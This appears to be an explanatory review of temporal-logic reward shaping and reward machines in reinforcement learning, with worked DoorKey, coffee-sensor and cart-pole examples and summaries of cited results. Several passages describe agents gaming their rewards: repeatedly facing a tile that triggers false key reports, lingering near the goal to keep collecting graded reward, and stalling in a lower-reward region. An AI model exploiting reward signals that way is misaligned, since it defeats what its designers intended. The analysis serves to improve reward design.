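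In *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Jiang, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) automatically build a reward-shaping function from a temporal logic formula that expresses a person's advice. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the optimal policy for the original reward can still be recovered. In all three test tasks, the agent learned faster with shaping, and its final policy was no worse than the baselines'.

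The argument about averages holds even when the advice is wrong, so wrong advice can slow learning but can't change which behavior is best in the long run. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 per round. A round takes 10 steps if the robot goes through a corridor and 20 if it goes around. Someone wrongly advises the robot to stay out of the corridor, so the designer gives the corridor a potential of 0 and everywhere else a potential of 5.

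| Treatment of the corridor | Average reward through it | Average reward around it |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Advice as a potential | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Advice as a penalty of 5 per visit | −0.40 | 0.05 |

With the potential, the robot loses 5 when it enters the corridor and gets 5 back when it leaves. Early in training, it may turn around or avoid the corridor because it hasn't yet learned that it will get the 5 back. If training stops at that point, the theorem doesn't help. With the penalty, the robot would avoid the corridor no matter how long it trained.

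### A lever that also opens the door

A rule can be true when the designer writes it and become false later. If someone adds a lever to DoorKey that opens the locked door, the agent can reach the goal without the key. The rule that it must first pick up the key and unlock the door is then no longer true.

In one made-up layout, an agent that uses the key picks it up after 10 steps, unlocks the door after 20 and reaches the goal after 30. An agent that uses the lever pulls it after 4 steps and reaches the goal after 12. The rewards are 0.1 for the key (?4), 0.5 for unlocking (?2) and 1 for the goal (?1), again with γ = 0.99.

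| Reward function | Key route | Lever route |
|---|---|---|
| Default reward | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Default reward plus the potentials for DoorKey | 3.74 | 3.89 |
| Zhou and Li's program | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| Zhou and Li's machine | 1.24 | 0 |
| The same machine, if pulling the lever counts as unlocking | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The lever is the better route under the default reward, and the potentials preserve that ranking. The program rewards the goal but not the steps towards it, so the key route looks better. The machine is worse still, because it rewards the goal only after the agent has unlocked something.

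Demonstrations can partly correct the program. If experts use the lever, only the agent's own trajectories include picking up the key and unlocking the door with it, so the fitted values of ?4 and ?2 would fall. With a reward of 1 for the goal, the lever route has the higher return once 0.90 × ?4 + 0.82 × ?2 falls below about 0.15. Values of 0.05 and 0.1 are low enough and satisfy the inequalities. But the program has no hole for pulling the lever, so the demonstrations can only make the key less attractive. An agent that hasn't found the lever gets no more guidance towards it than under the default reward.

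Demonstrations can't correct the machine, because an agent that ignores the key and pulls the lever gets a total of 0 whatever the five values are, the same as one that stands still. The values can bring the key route's total below 0, but they can't raise the lever route's total above it. Zhou and Li never tested a false rule, so these are consequences of the structure, not measured results.

The simplest repair, shown in the last row of the table, is for the labelling function to define "unlock" by its effect, a locked door becoming unlocked. Using the lever then counts as unlocking, and the machine works again. Designers can reduce this risk if they define events by their results instead of by the methods that produce them.

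If an expert used the lever in any of the recorded demonstrations, checking the rule against them would reveal the problem. If all the recordings predate the lever, the rule passes the check and the fitted values support it. The only evidence against the rule then comes when the agent succeeds in a way that the reward machine doesn't recognise. Systems that learn their own reward machines use such successes as counterexamples and search for a new machine, but Zhou and Li's algorithm does not. Even a new search wouldn't help if "pull lever" were missing from the list of event predicates.

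### A key pick-up that didn't happen

A true rule can also mislead the agent if the labelling function reports the wrong events. Suppose it sometimes reports that the agent has picked up the key when it hasn't. In the DoorKey machine, each report earns 0.1. If false reports occur at random in 1% of steps, they add an average of 0.001 per step, or 0.1 over an endless episode, and the agent can do little to get more. But if facing a certain yellow tile always triggers the report, an agent that keeps facing it collects 0.1 per step, for a return of 10, while finishing the task is worth at most 1.6. Whether the agent can cause the errors therefore matters more than their average rate.

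In KeyCorridor, a false pick-up causes a different problem. The machine moves to "Before Unlocking" and gives the agent the reward for finding the key, so the agent gets no reward when it later finds the real one.

The temporal rules could prevent some of this if a program checked them during the episode. An agent that carries one object at a time can't pick up the key twice without dropping it in between, so the program could reject any repeat pick-up with no drop since the previous one. The agent would then get a total reward of 0.1 from the yellow tile.

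Labelling errors nearly halved the success rate in one of the *RM-VLM* tests, and even an accurate sensor's reports of rare events are often wrong. Parac, Nodari and colleagues give the example of a grid of 108 cells, two of which have coffee, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time whether or not there is coffee. In 10,000 visits to random cells, the agent is at a coffee cell about 185 times, and the sensor reports coffee on 183 of those visits. It also reports coffee on 98 of the other 9,815 visits, so only 183 / (183 + 98) = 65% of its coffee reports are correct. For the office, which occupies a single cell, the same calculation gives 48%.

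Parac and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a probability for each state of the reward machine. After one report of coffee, it assigns 65% to "has coffee" and 35% to "no coffee yet". The policy network receives these probabilities as an input, and the shaping reward uses the average of the states' potentials, weighted by these probabilities. With the DoorKey potentials, an agent that assigns 65% to a pick-up would receive 0.67 instead of 1.02.

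The calculation treats reports at different steps as independent evidence, which is reasonable for random noise but not for the yellow tile. After five false reports in a row, each treated as 65% likely to be right, the probability of "no coffee yet" would be 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%, and the agent would be almost certain that it had got coffee when it hadn't.

Noise also makes counterexamples harder to interpret. If an agent fetches the coffee, takes it to the office and gets one sensor report of each, the correct machine assigns success a probability of only 0.65 × 0.48 = 31%. A system that replaced its machine after every such episode would soon be fitting sensor errors. Parac and colleagues calculate an error for each episode. For a success, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the machine assigned to success, which is 1.16 in this example. A machine that assigned a real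 success only 0.1%, as might happen if it left out a lever, would have an error of 6.9. The system looks for a new machine only when the average error over many episodes exceeds a threshold, and it keeps the old machine unless the new one fits the data better.

To find the new machine, the system turns each uncertain record into several definite ones by sampling each event according to its estimated probability. ILASP then searches for a small machine that explains most of them, and it can ignore unlikely records for a small penalty. A trained agent mostly repeats one route, so the system also adds examples generated from the old machine to preserve rare but valid routes.

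In tests with several levels of noise, agents with these learned machines did about as well as agents with handwritten ones and better than agents with a recurrent network and no machine. But the method assumes that the agent always knows for certain whether an episode succeeded, for instance because a person reports it. It also fixes the rewards at 1 for success and −1 for a dead end, so the tests don't show how noise affects reward values learned from demonstrations.

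### Partial credit for partial success

A rule that is true and correctly detected can still give the agent too little information. "Eventually reach the goal" stays false until the agent reaches the goal, so a reward based on it is as sparse as the default reward. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. These degrees combine as robustness values do, so "always" takes the smallest degree so far, except that "not" turns a degree v into 1 − v. A program called a monitor updates the degrees at each step and gives the agent a reward equal to the current degree of the whole formula multiplied by a weight.

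One of their examples is cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole upright. The degree of "balanced" is 1 for a vertical pole and falls to 0 at an angle of 0.209 radians, or 12 degrees. "Always balanced" has a weight of 4. With made-up angles, this gives:

| Step | Angle | Balanced | Always balanced | Graded reward | Yes/no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 3.6 | 4 |
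| 2 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 2.1 | 4 |

Unlike the yes/no reward, the graded reward distinguishes a wobble from a steady pole. But after the wobble at step 2, the agent can't earn more than 2.1 per step for balance, however well it recovers. The agent's state, as the paper defines it, doesn't include the stored minimum, so the agent can earn different rewards for the same cart and pole position without being able to observe why.

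Adalat and Belardinelli compared graded monitors, yes/no monitors and the environments' own handmade rewards in 12 environments. They measured task completion from 0 to 100%, averaged over the whole of training, so both fast learning and a good final policy raise the score. These are some of the results:

| Environment | Handmade reward | Yes/no monitor | Graded monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | 99.1% | 4.8% | 94.8% |
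| Pendulum | 74.4% | 45.0% | 72.1% |
| Mountain Car | 39.8% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Taxi (gridworld) | 71.2% | 46.5% | 52.8% |
| Island Navigation (gridworld) | 96.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Frozen Lake (gridworld) | 58.9% | 62.2% | 59.0% |

The graded monitor beat the yes/no monitor in 11 of the 12 environments. In Frozen Lake it was three points behind, with margins of error of only a tenth of a point, which contradicts the paper's claim that it always does at least as well. The handmade reward beat the graded monitor in nine environments. The graded monitor's large gains over the yes/no monitor came in tasks with a natural continuous measure of progress. In gridworlds, as Adalat and Belardinelli explain, the distance to the goal ignores obstacles and can lead the agent into dead ends. The cart-pole comparison also favours the graded monitor, because the task completion score is the average of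 the two degrees that this monitor rewards.

Rewarding an agent at every step for the degree to which it satisfies a rule can give it a reason not to finish the task. Suppose reaching the goal ends the episode, and the agent has come 90% of the way. If it waits there indefinitely, it receives 0.9 per step, for a return of 90 with γ = 0.99. If it finishes, it receives only about 1. Using the degree of satisfaction as a potential would remove the reason to wait, because the agent would then be rewarded only for changes in that degree.

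A reward machine can also guide the agent by dividing the task into stages. In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write the conditions of a reward machine in signal temporal logic. In one test, the agent must pick up a key and open a door in grids of increasing size. For each grid size, they trained five agents of each kind for 500,000 steps. The last column is calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

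| Grid | Mean score with the machine | Mean score with the default reward | Default-reward agents that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 6 | 0.95 | 0.18 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 × 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 5 of 5 |
| 8 × 8 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 4 of 5 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1 of 5 |

All the agents with the machine succeeded. The default-reward agents did as badly in the smallest grid as in the largest, so chance has a large effect on the means, which come from five runs per size. The comparison also doesn't isolate the contribution of the temporal logic. The two conditions are that the agent has had the key and has opened the door with it, and an ordinary reward machine could use the same events.

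### What a readable reward makes easier

A person who hears about the new lever can find the arrow in the DoorKey machine that has to change, which isn't possible with the weights of a neural reward. Before any agent trains on a machine, a reader can also see whether it rewards something it shouldn't.

This benefit depends on the labelling function as well as the formula. Olivieri and colleagues object that designers usually treat this function as a black box, which makes errors more likely and the formulas less interpretable. "Unlock the door only after picking up the key" is easy to read, but if a neural network decides what counts as picking up the key, a reader can't tell from the formula that a yellow tile also triggers that label.

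An agent can settle on a poor policy even when nothing in the reward is hidden. In another test by Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, the cart has to go to region A on the left, then to region B on the right, and stay there without dropping the pole. The machine gives 1 per step at first, 2 per step once the cart has reached A, and 10 per step in B. Some agents went to A and stayed on that side, collecting 2 per step until the episode ended, even though going on to B is clearly the best policy.

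By a rough calculation with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, staying is worth about 200, while a successful move to B is worth about 684 if it takes 50 steps. Dropping the pole ends the episode, so attempting the move is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least 20 to 29% of the time, depending on when the pole falls. An agent early in training succeeds less often, so it learns to stay and gets no practice at moving.

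Gómez Ruiz and colleagues use a single formula to describe the unwanted behaviour, in which the cart stays on the left for 300 steps, starting at some point between steps 100 and 200. A second machine ends the episode when this happens. With this machine, all ten training runs reached a total reward of about 3,000, whereas some of the ten runs without it stalled at around 800. Because the reward was readable, one added rule could fix the behaviour, but someone first had to notice what the agents were doing. The reward machine's diagram shows every reward value, but not the probability that an inexperienced agent drops the pole on the way to B.
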